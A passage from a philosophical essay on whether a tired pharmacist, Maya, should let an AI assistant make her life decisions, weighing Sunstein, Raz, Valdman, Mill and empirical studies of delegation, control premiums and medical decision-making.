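where D is the expected cost of the delegate's errors, S the cost of choosing and supervising the delegate, M the expected cost of her own errors, and E the effort of deciding for herself. An expected cost is the chance of an error multiplied by what the error would cost.

The figures in these two examples are invented. A bad two-year phone contract would cost Maya £10 a month more than she needs to pay, or £240 in all. If she chooses alone, she spends three hours of her time, which she values at £15 an hour, and has a 30% chance of ending up with a bad contract. If the assistant chooses, that chance is 10%, and she spends 40 minutes giving it her past bills and checking the result. For her career, the wrong job would cost her the equivalent of £60,000 over the years, and she would choose wrongly 40% of the time and the assistant 30%.

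| | Phone contract | Career |
|---|---|---|
| D: assistant's expected errors | £24 | £18,000 |
| S: choosing and supervising it | £10 | £1,000 |
| **Cost of delegating** | **£34** | **£19,000** |
| M: Maya's expected errors | £72 | £24,000 |
| E: effort of deciding | £45 | £2,000 |
| **Cost of deciding herself** | **£117** | **£26,000** |

The rule favours delegation in both columns, but only the first result is useful. Delegating the phone contract would save Maya enough hours that she would come out ahead even if the assistant chose badly up to about 45% of the time, which is worse than her own record. She can also check the figures against her old bills and other companies' prices.

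For the career decision, the effort Maya saves is small compared with the stakes, so the choice depends almost entirely on whether she or the assistant is less likely to be wrong. If the assistant's error rate were 45% instead of 30%, delegating would cost £28,000, and under the rule she should decide for herself. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. There is no record of how often assistants choose the right career for people like Maya, and her own record is limited to the few jobs she has taken, since she can't see how the alternatives would have turned out.

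The £60,000 figure is no more reliable. Maya can work out the difference in salary and rent, but not what it would be worth to her at forty-five to have stayed with Owen, or whether the new city would change what she wants. Sunstein defines an error as a suboptimal outcome "whatever the criteria for deciding what is optimal". Maya obviously wants the cheapest phone contract that covers her calls and data, but choosing the criterion is a large part of her career decision. If the assistant decides that salary matters more than Owen and recommends the better-paid job, it makes no error by that criterion, but Maya may still be miserable.

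The effort of supervision is also hard to estimate. Maya can check a phone contract just by reading a bill, but to check seriously whether a job suits her, she would have to think about what she wants from her work. S would then approach E, and she would save very little.

Sunstein would not expect the sum to settle such a case. He warns that no single metric covers all the costs, which include guilt, boredom and expected regret as well as time and money, and he treats the wish to take or avoid responsibility separately. The rule is still useful for sorting decisions. It works when someone can count and price the errors, and by that test Maya could reasonably hand over most of her household bills.

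### Raz's service conception of authority

Even if Maya would do better by obeying the assistant, it may not have authority over her. It has authority only if its telling her to take the job is itself a reason to take it. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority's job is to help people act on reasons they already have.

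The main condition is the normal justification thesis. An authority is legitimate over a person on some matter only if she would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For instance, Maya's overdraft is a reason to spend less whether or not anyone tells her to. If she keeps within her means more reliably by following the assistant's budget than by drawing up her own, the assistant meets this condition for her budget.

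Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where it is better to conform to reason than to decide for oneself without the authority's help. Few people would think deciding for themselves matters more than deciding well when it comes to household bills, but many would think so about choosing a partner. So even an assistant that judged Maya's relationships better than she does might have no authority to tell her to leave Owen. The condition doesn't specify which matters are exempt, so anyone applying it also needs an account of what deciding for oneself is worth.

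Maya would have to apply both conditions to each area separately. The assistant could have authority over her budget but not her relationship. Nobody could say whether her job met the first condition, because the evidence missing for the cost rule is missing here too. Her message hands over everything at once, which goes well beyond what the theory could support.

Neither condition mentions consent. This implies that Maya cannot give the assistant authority just by asking for orders, but also that it might have authority over her budget before she asks. The second implication seems odd, because a brilliant accountant doesn't gain the right to command her neighbour just because he would be richer if he obeyed. The philosopher Stephen Darwall, a critic of Raz, holds that authority over another person can be justified only from within relations in which people make claims on each other and acknowledge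 them. Raz's account may therefore explain when Maya has good reason to follow the assistant better than it explains who has a right to give her orders.

Raz thinks a legitimate authority's directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons. Two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator similarly agree to act on the ruling instead of on their own view of the merits. To do that, they must be able to tell what the ruling is. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), a paper on generative AI and lawmaking, one of Raz's practical requirements is that people can identify a directive and its content without balancing reasons. "Take the job" meets this requirement, but "Take it if the salary matters more to you than Owen does" doesn't, because Maya would have to do the balancing herself to find out whether she is being told to take the job.

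Some philosophers think nobody can obey in this way and stay autonomous. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, contrasts Raz with Robert Wolff, who claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. A defender of Raz can reply that Maya uses her own reason when she recognises that she budgets badly and follows something that budgets better. The reply is convincing as long as she still has grounds for believing that what she follows budgets better than she does.

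If Maya's budgeting gets worse because she no longer does any, the gap between her and the assistant widens, and the normal justification thesis supports the assistant's authority more strongly than before. This is awkward for Raz, because the assistant would have gained part of its authority by making her less capable. Raz's defender could answer that the reasons that apply to Maya include keeping her abilities, so an assistant that served those reasons properly would sometimes make her draw up the budget herself. Maya didn't ask for such an assistant, and she might not welcome it.

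### Delegating the monitoring too

Sunstein's and Raz's arguments both depend on someone noticing when the delegation has stopped working. Sunstein says that controlling a delegate may be a serious problem and suggests several remedies. The person delegating can demote the delegate to an adviser. She can also usually end the arrangement, and sometimes it is enough that the delegate knows this.

A person who makes decisions for someone else, and might lose that role, has a motive to do it well. With an AI assistant, the motive belongs mainly to the company that runs it, which wants to keep Maya as a customer and may make the assistant more agreeable without improving its decisions.

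*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) points out that patients in a good health system can trust doctors without monitoring every decision, partly because doctors and patients have aligned interests. The paper argues that empirical verification, trust and aligned interests are often absent when institutions exercise power through computer systems. Maya relies on verification at work when she hands out tablets that she knows others have tested. Nobody has done comparable tests on an assistant's choice of careers or partners.

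So Maya has to do some monitoring herself, and she may not want to. She could instead have the assistant review the arrangement every month and tell her if she should stop. Under the cost rule, S then falls almost to nothing, but D rises because errors last longer. A budgeting mistake of £50 a month costs £150 if she finds it after three months and £1,200 if nobody finds it for two years.

The monthly review would also draw on the same information as the original orders. If the assistant's record of Owen consists mostly of quarrels, the review will probably confirm that Maya was right to leave him. A second assistant from another company might catch some mistakes, such as a miscalculated rent, but it would have only the information that Maya or the first assistant gave it. Someone would also have to judge whether it was any good. A friend who has met Owen would at least have her own information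 about him.

If Maya hands over the monitoring completely, she keeps her legal power to stop and her feelings, which she can't delegate. Misery might make her stop when no review would. But it is a crude signal, since a bad arrangement can be comfortable for years, and it loses most of its use if she asks the assistant what her unhappiness means and accepts the answer.

The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* makes a related objection to Sunstein's proposals for AI "Choice Engines", which leave people free to opt out. It argues that a system can eliminate someone as a "thinking and valuing person" without coercion, by doing the thinking and valuing so well that she never has to. An opt-out then offers little protection, because she would need those faculties to decide whether to use it. The fraction experiments are only weak evidence that this happens. The objection applies most strongly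 to someone who has delegated the monitoring, since she has given up the task that would have kept her using those faculties.

### Whether one choice can authorise every later one

One choice can authorise many later ones. A patient who agrees to an operation authorises the surgeon to make dozens of decisions that she could not describe, and nobody expects her to approve each one. But her consent covers only decisions that serve the purpose she understood when she agreed, so the surgeon may not also remove a healthy kidney.

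Maya's message has hardly any purpose of this sort. When she wrote it, she was thinking about one job offer, one partner and an overdraft. If the assistant tells her two years later to move abroad, or to cut off a sister who borrows money, she did promise herself to obey, but she never considered orders like these. Her reasons may also have changed. If Owen's father dies and Owen becomes willing to move, she will be in a situation she made no judgement about when she wrote the message.

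A defender of the arrangement could use Mill's point about people who stay voluntarily to argue that Maya authorises each order again by continuing to obey. But if she has stopped checking how things are going, her obedience adds no authorisation beyond her original decision.

Maya's message may be enough to ensure that the assistant's later orders don't wrong her, because she asked for them and could have refused. But she needs more than that to govern the life that results. Sunstein's second-order agency includes deciding *when* to make one's own choices, which a person cannot do once and for all on a single evening. He gives good reasons for letting Maya stop choosing her phone contract, her bedtime and perhaps much else, but they apply to someone who can still decide to start choosing again.

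## Whether living by your own choices matters if another would choose better

Most objections to Maya's arrangement so far have concerned risks, such as the assistant choosing badly or Maya finding that she can no longer stop. In *Outsourcing Self-Government* (*Ethics*, 2010), the philosopher Mikhail Valdman set such risks aside and asked what a person would lose if experts faithful to her own values managed her life for her. He argued that governing one's own life has no value in itself, which is why *Autonomy and Orthonomy* lists him among the critics of autonomy.

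### The argument for outsourcing

A reconstruction of the argument begins with Maya as the client of a team of experts who know what she cares about, including how much Owen matters to her and how much she minds being poor. They understand jobs, money and sleep better than she does, and they gain nothing from her choosing one thing over another. They try to choose whatever best serves her values, without trying to improve those values.

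When Maya makes her own decisions, she serves those values rather badly, as her overdraft shows. Her life would be closer to the one she wants if the experts were in charge, so anyone who thinks she should decline has to name something she would lose that is worth more than what she would gain.

Most of the obvious reasons to value making your own choices are effects of choosing. Maya might enjoy planning a holiday, learn from a mistake or feel proud of a good month. But faithful experts would take these effects into account, leaving the holidays to her if she enjoyed planning them and giving her practice at budgeting if she needed it. The only difference left would be who makes the choices, and on this argument that difference has no value of its own. It implies that people are usually right to run their own lives because hardly anyone else knows or cares enough to do it better, but that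 they would have no reason to mind handing over the work to someone who did.

Who chose a life may matter apart from how the life turns out, because who did something can matter apart from its results. Suppose Maya has a loving letter from Owen, and an assistant could have produced the same letter word for word. Even if both letters would have affected her identically, she might reasonably care which one she had.

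Real assistants also fall well short of Valdman's experts. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that language models carry values users did not choose, such as preferences about what counts as a good outcome, which come from training and corporate design decisions. A user who takes the output for neutral information may adopt those values without noticing. Maya therefore has good reason to doubt that her assistant is faithful to her, but this doesn't answer Valdman, who assumes that the experts are faithful.

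*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) applies the same assumption to AI. It argues that even if a vastly more intelligent system shared human values perfectly, people would have to choose between a better life and their freedom, and that becoming "a slave" to the system would still make sense. The paper treats giving up that freedom as a real loss. Valdman asks why it should be one if the life is better by the person's own standards.

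### Self-authorship as part of wellbeing

One reply is that self-authorship, shaping one's life by one's own decisions, is part of what makes a life go well. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, thinks it benefits people whether or not they want it. He thinks it lies in how people pursue other things, such as work or friendship, and that few people have it as a goal. On this view, Maya could lose something by giving up her choices even though she wants to be rid of them.

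Wall describes someone very like Valdman's client. This person has almost no options but is lucky enough to lead the kind of life they want. They get what they would have chosen, and get it because they would have chosen it, but they have no control over whether they get it. Wall thinks such a life lacks something. In another of his cases, a person deliberates over several options, picks the best, and then discovers it was the only one available. The deliberation and the result are the same as they would have been with real options, but Wall expects the person to feel that the choice lacked something significant.

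These cases separate control from its results more cleanly than most. But they rely on a judgement that Valdman's defenders may not share, and Wall acknowledges that he assumes autonomy is part of wellbeing without arguing for it. Unlike Maya, the person in the first case never chose the arrangement. Wall replies that even a freely chosen life can leave a person with much less autonomy later, and that an account of wellbeing should count this as a loss. But this assumes that the later autonomy was worth having, which is the point in dispute.

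Wall counts autonomy as one good among several, alongside knowledge and achievement. So even if he is right, Maya could lose some autonomy and still be better off overall.

Raz, whose account of authority lets people follow better judges on many matters, also defended an ideal of the autonomous life. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life, and argues that this requires an adequate range of options. His example of someone without such a range is a man trapped in a pit, with enough food to survive but nothing to decide except such matters as when to eat it. The man plainly doesn't run his life. But he is also wretched, and as Wall observes, it is hard to see how anyone could be satisfied with life in the pit. The example therefore can't show whether someone with a good life would miss making their own choices.

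Raz has another argument that does apply to Maya. He thinks that in a society where people choose their own careers and spouses, they can prosper only if they are good at living autonomously. Maya's employers and friends will expect her to know what she wants, and Owen will want to know that she stayed because she wanted to. This gives her a strong reason to keep making her own choices, but the reason depends on the society she lives in. Raz doesn't claim that people in every society need autonomy to live well.

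### Mill on individuality

Mill devoted a chapter of *On Liberty* to individuality, which its title calls "one of the elements of well-being". Several of his arguments are about the effects of individuality. He says that people differ too much for one pattern of life to suit them all, just as a man can't get shoes that fit unless they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. But Valdman's experts would fit their choices to each person. Mill also values people who try new ways of living because others can learn from them. That benefits other people, and Maya could stop providing it without being worse off herself.

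His argument about human faculties is harder to classify. A person who lets the world choose his plan of life, Mill writes, needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Someone who chooses it himself has to observe, reason, judge and then hold to his decision, and these powers grow with use, as muscles do. Choosing causes this growth, but Mill regards the developed powers as part of a good life and not just a means to one. Valdman's experts could reply that Maya exercises most of them every day at the hospital. Mill would then have to show that running her own life develops something that checking prescriptions doesn't.

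Mill also anticipated Valdman's question. He admits that a man might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm without using any of these powers, but asks what that man's "comparative worth as a human being" would be. He says it matters what sort of people do things, as well as what they do. Here Mill does claim a value that is not an effect of choosing. But Wall separates wellbeing from personal excellence, which may make a life more admirable without making it better for the person who lives it. Mill's remark might therefore show that an obedient Maya is less admirable without showing that she is worse off.

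Mill comes closest to valuing choice for its own sake when he writes that a person's own way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". He gives no separate argument for this, and Wall declines to go that far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral and political autonomy raises the obvious difficulty of explaining why a person's autonomy should be valuable in itself when she uses it to harm herself or make rash choices. Maya, for example, might say her autonomy wasn't worth much on the nights she spent money she didn't have.

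### Arguments from achievement

Valdman's critics can also appeal to achievement. In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford analyses an achievement as something a person brings about competently through a difficult process. If someone wins a chess game by playing moves a computer gives her, her win isn't an achievement in this sense. If running a life well is also an achievement, Maya can't achieve it by following orders, however well things turn out. On this argument, unlike most of Mill's, the value lies in what she does rather than in the results.

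But the argument applies to only part of what Maya is giving up. A marathon runner who follows her coach's training plan still deserves credit for her time. Maya would likewise deserve credit for saving £200 a month on a budget the assistant drew up, since keeping to a budget is at least as hard as writing one. She would lose the credit for the plan. But people often pass up chances to achieve something without seeming worse off, as Maya does when she pays someone to repair her boiler. A critic of outsourcing has to explain why planning a life is different. The best explanation is probably that a life includes nearly everything else a person does, so someone who never plans hers has no part in deciding which of her achievements are worth pursuing.

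In *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), Thomas Hurka tries to find value in choice itself. He argues that a person who picks one of ten options is responsible for bringing about that one and for not bringing about the other nine, while someone with only one option has less influence on how things are. This difference exists whether or not the choice turns out well. But the argument also seems to imply that having more toothpastes to choose from makes a shopper's life slightly better. And it counts only weakly against Maya's arrangement, because each time she obeys she could still do something else.

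### What "better" means when the choice changes the chooser

The argument so far assumes that the experts can tell which choice is better. Wall borrows the term "creative pluralism" from Nozick for cases where they can't, because the options realise different values and no single ranking of them is correct. Maya's choice between a life built around Owen and one built around a demanding career may be such a case. If so, an expert has no better answer to give her, and Nozick thought that people express their individuality through the choices they make in such cases. Valdman's supporters could reply that if neither life is better, it can't matter much who picks. But if Maya picks, she at least settles which of the two values her life will express, and no expert is better qualified to settle that for her.

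Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) uses "opting" to mean a choice that is likely to change a person's core beliefs and desires, can't be undone, and is made in full awareness of both facts. The person typically remains haunted by the option they rejected. Marrying, emigrating and having a child can be such choices. She describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had become boring after having theirs. He had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy.

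Rational choice normally means choosing what best serves one's beliefs and desires, but the man's desires changed after he had the child. Maya's could change too. Suppose that if she moves, she will grow to love the work, and will then rate the move at 8 out of 10 and the life she left at 4. If she stays, she will grow closer to Owen's family and give the opposite ratings. Either way, she will later say she chose well. Experts told to be faithful to her values would need to know whether to follow her present values or those she will have later. If they go by how satisfied she will be later, the two choices tie. They could go by her present values instead, but by that standard they would have told Ullmann-Margalit's man not to have the child.

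L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that the difficulty starts before anyone's values change. Some experiences teach people what something is like in a way no description can, and some also change what they care about most. Her best-known example is the choice to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it, but they are vampires now, and a human can't know what their life is like. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, so a person can't assign a value to the outcome by imagining it.

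An assistant might avoid this problem by using data on thousands of people like Maya who moved for work. Paul objects that people who make such a decision purely on that evidence, setting aside their own perspective, give up the kind of authentic choice by which they hope to shape their lives. She suggests they decide instead whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. Maya can answer that question from her present preferences.

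The two philosophers show that on the largest questions "better" may have no settled meaning until somebody decides whose standards count. If the experts decide that, they are no longer just serving Maya's values. Neither philosopher shows that Maya would choose better than the experts, since she can't see her future self any more clearly than they can. Valdman's case works best for matters like her phone contract, where the standard isn't in doubt. A new job would be only partly transformative for someone who already works as a pharmacist, so data about rents and hours would still help, though data would help much less in deciding whether to have a child.

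### What people pay to stay in control

Many people behave as if control were worth having for its own sake. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) analysed the choices of 50 people in London who had to pick the better of two shapes. In one block of trials, participants won £10 for a correct choice, and in the other they lost £10 for a wrong one. They first practised alone for 120 trials. The outcomes were random, so everyone was right half the time.

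In the next part, they could delegate each choice to an "artificial advisor", which they knew was an algorithm. They could see its success rate and its fee. Delegating was more profitable on half the trials, but people did it on only about 29%. When delegating was more profitable, they still kept the choice 47% of the time in the gain block and 48% in the loss block. When keeping the choice was more profitable, they delegated only about 5% of the time. These errors cost them around 70p a trial.

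The researchers also estimated how good an adviser had to be before people were equally likely to delegate or choose for themselves. In the gain block, guessing was worth £5 on average, but the adviser had to be worth £8.15, a "control premium" of £3.15. People would usually have guessed rather than use an adviser that was right 80% of the time and charged £1, which was worth about £7. In the loss block, the premium was £4.18. Part of the premium came from overconfidence, since people thought they were right 57% of the time. Allowing for that reduced the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53.

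An earlier experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, *The Control Premium* (2014), found the same tendency in a quiz. Participants could bet that they would answer a question correctly or that a partner would. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues report that participants should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, given their stated beliefs, but did so 64.9% of the time, giving up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings. Bartling, Fehr and Herz, using a different design, also concluded that people value decision rights beyond what those rights help them earn. In a related experiment by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, people in charge delegated too little even when it left both sides worse off. The researchers attributed this mainly to a dislike of being overruled.

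The shapes experiment measured what people believed about their own accuracy but not whether they trusted the advisers' advertised success rates. After 120 trials without finding a pattern, a participant might well have wondered how an algorithm could be right 90% of the time. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also infer that people knew they were paying for control, because on average they accurately estimated how often they had delegated correctly. But a person can know that about a quarter of her decisions about delegating were wrong without knowing that she tends to err by keeping control.

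### Why paying for control doesn't prove its value

Even if the premium is real, it shows only that people want control, which may not be good for them. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may come to like choosing because what they choose for themselves usually suits them better, and that they then like it even where, as with the shapes, it can't help. The preference may also have evolved because people learn more from rewards they have obtained themselves. Valdman can accept both explanations, since they trace the wish for control to its usual benefits. He can also accept that participants may simply have enjoyed choosing, because his experts would take that enjoyment into account.

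Maya, by contrast, would pay to be rid of control. If paying for control proved that it was valuable, her willingness to pay to lose it would prove that it was a burden for her, and nobody who believes in self-authorship would accept that inference. Wall couldn't, since he thinks autonomy benefits people regardless of their attitude to it. Experiments on willingness to pay can't settle whether he is right. They are better evidence of what people will tolerate, and they suggest that many people would turn down an arrangement like Maya's even if it left them better off.

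### Whether personal choice helps everyone equally

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect the value of choice to vary between cultures, but they didn't test this. The best-known test is Iyengar and Lepper's *Rethinking the Value of Choice* (1999). In one experiment, children aged seven to nine in San Francisco worked on word puzzles. Some picked the type of puzzle themselves, some were told that the experimenter had picked it, and others were told that their mothers had. White American children solved the most puzzles when they had chosen for themselves. Asian American children solved the most when they believed their mothers had chosen, and the fewest when they believed the experimenter had.

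This is a small matter compared with a career, and the children all lived in one American city, so the study is weak evidence about whole cultures. But it is evidence against the idea that people are always most motivated when they choose for themselves. It also seems to matter a lot who chooses instead, and an assistant that has known Maya for a few months is probably more like the experimenter than her mother.

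Other psychologists argue that people everywhere benefit from endorsing what they do, whoever thought of it first. In *Differentiating Autonomy From Individualism and Independence*, Chirkov, Ryan and colleagues (2003) asked students in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they followed various cultural practices. In all four countries, students who agreed with the practices they followed tended to report higher wellbeing than those who followed them under pressure. The survey can't establish that agreement raised wellbeing, since happier people may find more to agree with. If it did, Maya could do well when she follows orders she would have given herself, but badly when she follows orders only because she resolved to.

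## Parents and patients who want someone else to decide

Maya wants orders because she is tired and manages her own affairs badly. Other people want to be spared a decision because they could not bear to have made it. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) studied parents whose newborn babies died after life support ended. The researchers call a choice tragic when the stakes are high and every option is so bad that choosing hurts even if the best one is clear.

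### The parents

The researchers analysed 19 interviews, nine from the United States and ten from France, with parents they had contacted two to three months after their baby's death. The American parents had made the decision to limit treatment. In France, doctors had made it and assumed the parents' consent. For babies this ill, ending treatment meant almost certain death, while continuing it offered a slightly better chance of survival, but with severe brain damage.

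The American parents often blamed themselves. One mother felt she had "played a part in an execution", though she also thought the decision was right for her son. None of the French parents mentioned guilt. They grieved too, but most seemed to cope better, and some took comfort in thinking that the doctors had spared their baby futile treatment.

Parents in both groups had mixed feelings about their role. An American mother was angry that staff had operated without asking her, but she also wondered how they had got her to agree to end treatment. A French mother said she preferred the doctors to decide, then said they should not decide alone to stop treatment. Parents in both countries wanted to know what was happening, whoever was deciding.

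These interviews can't show that making the decision caused the guilt. The French doctors said less about alternatives, and the American parents dealt with changing medical teams and seemed to trust their doctors less. The American parents also had less power than they thought, since doctors often offered the choice when the baby was already dying.

### Imagining the same decision

To separate the act of choosing from these differences, Botti and colleagues ran three experiments in which students at Cornell University imagined being the parents of Julie, a premature baby with a brain haemorrhage. Julie would die without a ventilator, and with one she had a 40% chance of dying and a 60% chance of surviving unable to speak, walk or interact with others. Some students made the decision and others read that the doctors had made it. Both groups then rated feelings such as distress and guilt from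 1 to 9, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score, where higher meant worse.

| What the doctors did | Student decided | Doctors decided |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: explained both options; if deciding, ended treatment | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| Experiment 1: ended treatment without mentioning the alternative | (same group) | 7.53 |
| Experiment 2: explained both options; if deciding, continued treatment | 6.97 | 6.25 |
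| Experiment 3: explained both options; if deciding, ended treatment | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| Experiment 3: the same, but said there was nothing else to be done | 6.81 | 6.89 |

Students who decided generally felt worse, even though in the first experiment they were more confident that the best decision had been made. But having the doctors decide helped only if the doctors explained the alternative. In the second experiment, it helped whether or not students agreed with the doctors' decision, although the doctors decided for only 35 students.

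In the third experiment, a firm medical opinion removed the difference. Botti and colleagues suggest that doctors could use such opinions to relieve parents while leaving them the decision, though they warn that parents in this position are easily influenced. But the averages show that the difference disappeared partly because students felt worse when the doctors decided, so the remedy looks less promising.

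The differences are about a point or less on a nine-point scale, and imagining Julie for fifteen minutes, as the students did, is different from losing a child. The score also combined guilt with other feelings, so it doesn't show that guilt itself fell.

The students disliked making the choice but were reluctant to give it up. In the first experiment, those who had to decide rated how much they liked doing so at 1.6 out of 9, and how much they would rather have had the doctors decide at 2.7. Students who had learned both options and left the decision to the doctors were keener to have made it themselves, at 4.8. Maya sounds surer that she wants someone else to decide, but she has not yet been told to leave Owen.

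### What patients want from their doctors

Adults who are ill themselves often want a doctor to decide. In a 1992 Canadian study, Degner and Sloan found that 59% of people newly diagnosed with cancer wanted doctors to choose their treatment, while 64% of the members of the public surveyed thought they would want to choose their own if they developed cancer. The gap suggests that healthy people may predict badly what they will want when they are ill, though it doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the two groups were different people. Maya may have the opposite problem, because she is asking for orders while exhausted and may want to make her own choices again after a month of good sleep.

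Later figures are lower. *Preferred Roles in Treatment Decision Making Among Patients With Cancer* (Singh, 2010) pooled six North American studies, including Degner and Sloan's, with 3,491 patients in total. Of these patients, 25% preferred a passive role, 49% wanted to share the decision and 26% wanted to make it themselves.

"Passive" covers two different wishes. *Decisional Conflict About Contralateral Prophylactic Mastectomy in Patients with Breast Cancer* gives the wording of the questionnaire's five roles. In one passive role, the doctor makes the final decision but seriously considers the patient's opinion. In the other, which is closer to Maya's message, the patient leaves all treatment decisions to the doctor. Only 9% of the patients in the pooled studies chose this second role.

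Newer studies have found widely different results. *Patients' preferences in therapeutic decision-making in digestive oncology* reports that 49% of 115 French patients preferred a passive role. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, only 8% of 71 kidney transplant patients did. The samples are small and the illnesses differ, so the figures don't show a trend.

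People who want a doctor to decide still usually want to be heard. ENTtoday's *Study* (2006) describes a survey of 2,765 people in which 52% preferred to leave final decisions to their doctors, but 96% wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinions. In *Patients' Preferences for Participation in Treatment Decision-Making at the End of Life*, almost all of the advanced cancer patients interviewed found it hard to pick a single role in decision-making, because what they wanted would depend on the situation and the decision.

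Doctors can't safely assume that a patient wants to be spared the decision. Among patients in the pooled studies who reported both their preferred and actual roles, 39% did not have the role they preferred. More of these patients wanted a larger say than a smaller one.

### Handing over a choice one might regret

Outside hospitals, too, people sometimes delegate decisions to avoid blaming themselves. Steffel and Williams argue in *Delegating Decisions* (2018) that people hand over difficult choices to avoid regret. In their terms, people can be disappointed by a bad outcome no matter who caused it, but they regret it only if they feel responsible.

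In one of eight experiments, students imagined having a neck injury and either decided whether to have surgery or let their doctor decide. When the doctor explained the options in plain language, 20% let the doctor decide, compared with 38% when the doctor explained the same options in medical jargon. The difficulty of a decision affected delegation more than its importance did. People picking a new family doctor were about as likely to delegate when the choice would bind them for a year as when they could switch at any time.

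They also delegated to people who knew no more than they did, so they can't all have been looking for expertise. In an experiment about choosing a foreign film to rent, 68% were willing to let a friend choose if the friend had seen both films, and 42% if the friend had seen neither. When their own preferences were close, 54% delegated even to the friend who had seen neither.

The direct evidence on regret comes from an experiment on choosing ice cream. People who expected more regret were more inclined to delegate, while expected disappointment had no direct effect. But the researchers asked about regret only after people had said whether they wanted to delegate, so some may have been explaining a preference they had already stated.

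Delegating doesn't remove responsibility completely. When people imagined disliking an ice cream they had chosen, they rated their own responsibility at 5.9 out of 7. When they imagined having asked the server to choose, they rated it at 4.5, still higher than the 3.3 they gave the server. Maya may find that "the assistant told me to" comforts her less than she expects.

People seem to want a delegate who can take the blame, especially when the choice affects someone else. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* reports experiments by Steffel, Williams and a colleague in which people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when they were making it for someone else. The World Economic Forum's *Delegation dilemma* (2016) quotes the researchers' finding that people delegated only to someone of equal or higher status who would be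 officially responsible for the outcome. A hospital consultant meets both conditions, but an AI assistant can't be officially responsible for anything, whether or not people blame it.

Steffel and Williams think their participants gave up choices more readily than Botti's because nobody had taken the choice away from them. This helps Maya's case, since she is handing over her decisions voluntarily. It also suggests that she may feel differently about an order on a matter she never meant to hand over.

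### When delegation is easiest to defend

The French parents did not, strictly speaking, delegate anything, because nobody had asked them. But few people would have thought less of a parent who had asked the doctor to decide. Three features of such a parent's situation explain why, and Maya's four requests share few of them.

Every option open to the parent is terrible, and thinking for another week won't produce a good one. She loses little by not choosing and may be spared years of guilt. Maya's budget and bedtime are very different, because she knows roughly what would be good for her and has trouble doing it. Her decisions about the job and Owen are closer to the parent's, since she will lose something either way, but she could be happy in either life. The parent already knows that she loves her baby, but Maya's fear of regret may also be useful. If she dreads being told to leave Owen,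 that is evidence of how much she wants to stay.

The parent is also handing over only one decision. The doctor decides about the ventilator and gains no say over whether the parent has another child or goes back to work. Maya could ask about the job alone, or about Owen alone, and stop there. But a budget and a timetable need new decisions every week.

Finally, the doctor is trained, accountable and present. A specialist in newborn medicine has treated many babies like this one and can explain what survival would involve. She can lose her licence for serious misconduct. She has examined the baby, and if the parents hesitate, she can notice and talk to them again the next morning. Maya's assistant may be good at budgets, but no training qualifies it to say whether she should leave Owen. It also has no licence to lose and has never met him.

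The budget also fails most of these tests, but the tests matter most when a decision is serious and hard to reverse, as leaving Owen would be. For a decision like that, the parent has good reason to trust her delegate, but Maya has very little reason to trust hers.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Some patients can't decide or delegate because they are unconscious or have advanced dementia. Relatives often decide for them and try to choose what the patient would have chosen, but they are not very good at predicting this. In 2006, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies that compared relatives' and other representatives' predictions with patients' own answers about hypothetical illnesses. The predictions were right about 68% of the time.

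Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014 that a "patient preference predictor" could help. This statistical model would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material such as the patient's own emails and medical records. Their paper did not test such a system.

An older test suggests that a fairly simple predictor could predict patients' wishes as well as relatives do. Smucker and colleagues reported in 2000 that assuming elderly patients wanted what most of their peers wanted was about as accurate as asking the representatives they had chosen. But tests like this need people who can still state their wishes. Degner and Sloan found a gap between patients and the public, which gives reason to doubt that healthy people's answers will hold once they are ill.

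The main objection is that a correct prediction may still fail to respect the patient. Suppose a model predicts that a man would refuse a ventilator because most men of his age and education do. His age and education are not his reasons for refusing, and he might be offended that his doctors relied on them. Defenders can reply that relatives also guess, often by projecting their own wishes, and that a model trained on the man's writing would at least draw on what he had said.

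Predicting a patient's wishes also does not settle who should decide. Sulmasy, Hughes and colleagues (2007), in *How Would Terminally Ill Patients Have Others Make Decisions for Them*, asked patients what part they would want relatives and doctors to play if they lost the capacity to decide. A man might prefer his daughter to decide even if he knew a model would predict his wishes better. He might also want the model to advise her, so that she would not feel, as some of the American parents did, that she had caused the death.

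A predictor would be much less useful to Maya, who can still say what she wants. If it accurately predicted her spending and followed that prediction, she would stay overdrawn. If she hasn't decided whether to leave Owen, a prediction that she will wouldn't give her a reason to go.

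## Coin flips, lots and oracles

Some people in Steffel and Williams's experiments let a friend pick a film that the friend hadn't seen. A coin toss is even less informed, but in an experiment by the American economist Steven Levitt, thousands of people used one to help them decide whether to leave a job or a partner.

### Levitt's experiment

Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, studied whether people make major decisions well. Comparing people who quit their jobs with those who stay can't show this, because the groups differ in many other ways, and researchers can't order people to resign or divorce. He therefore looked for people who were already struggling to decide and randomly encouraged them toward one option.

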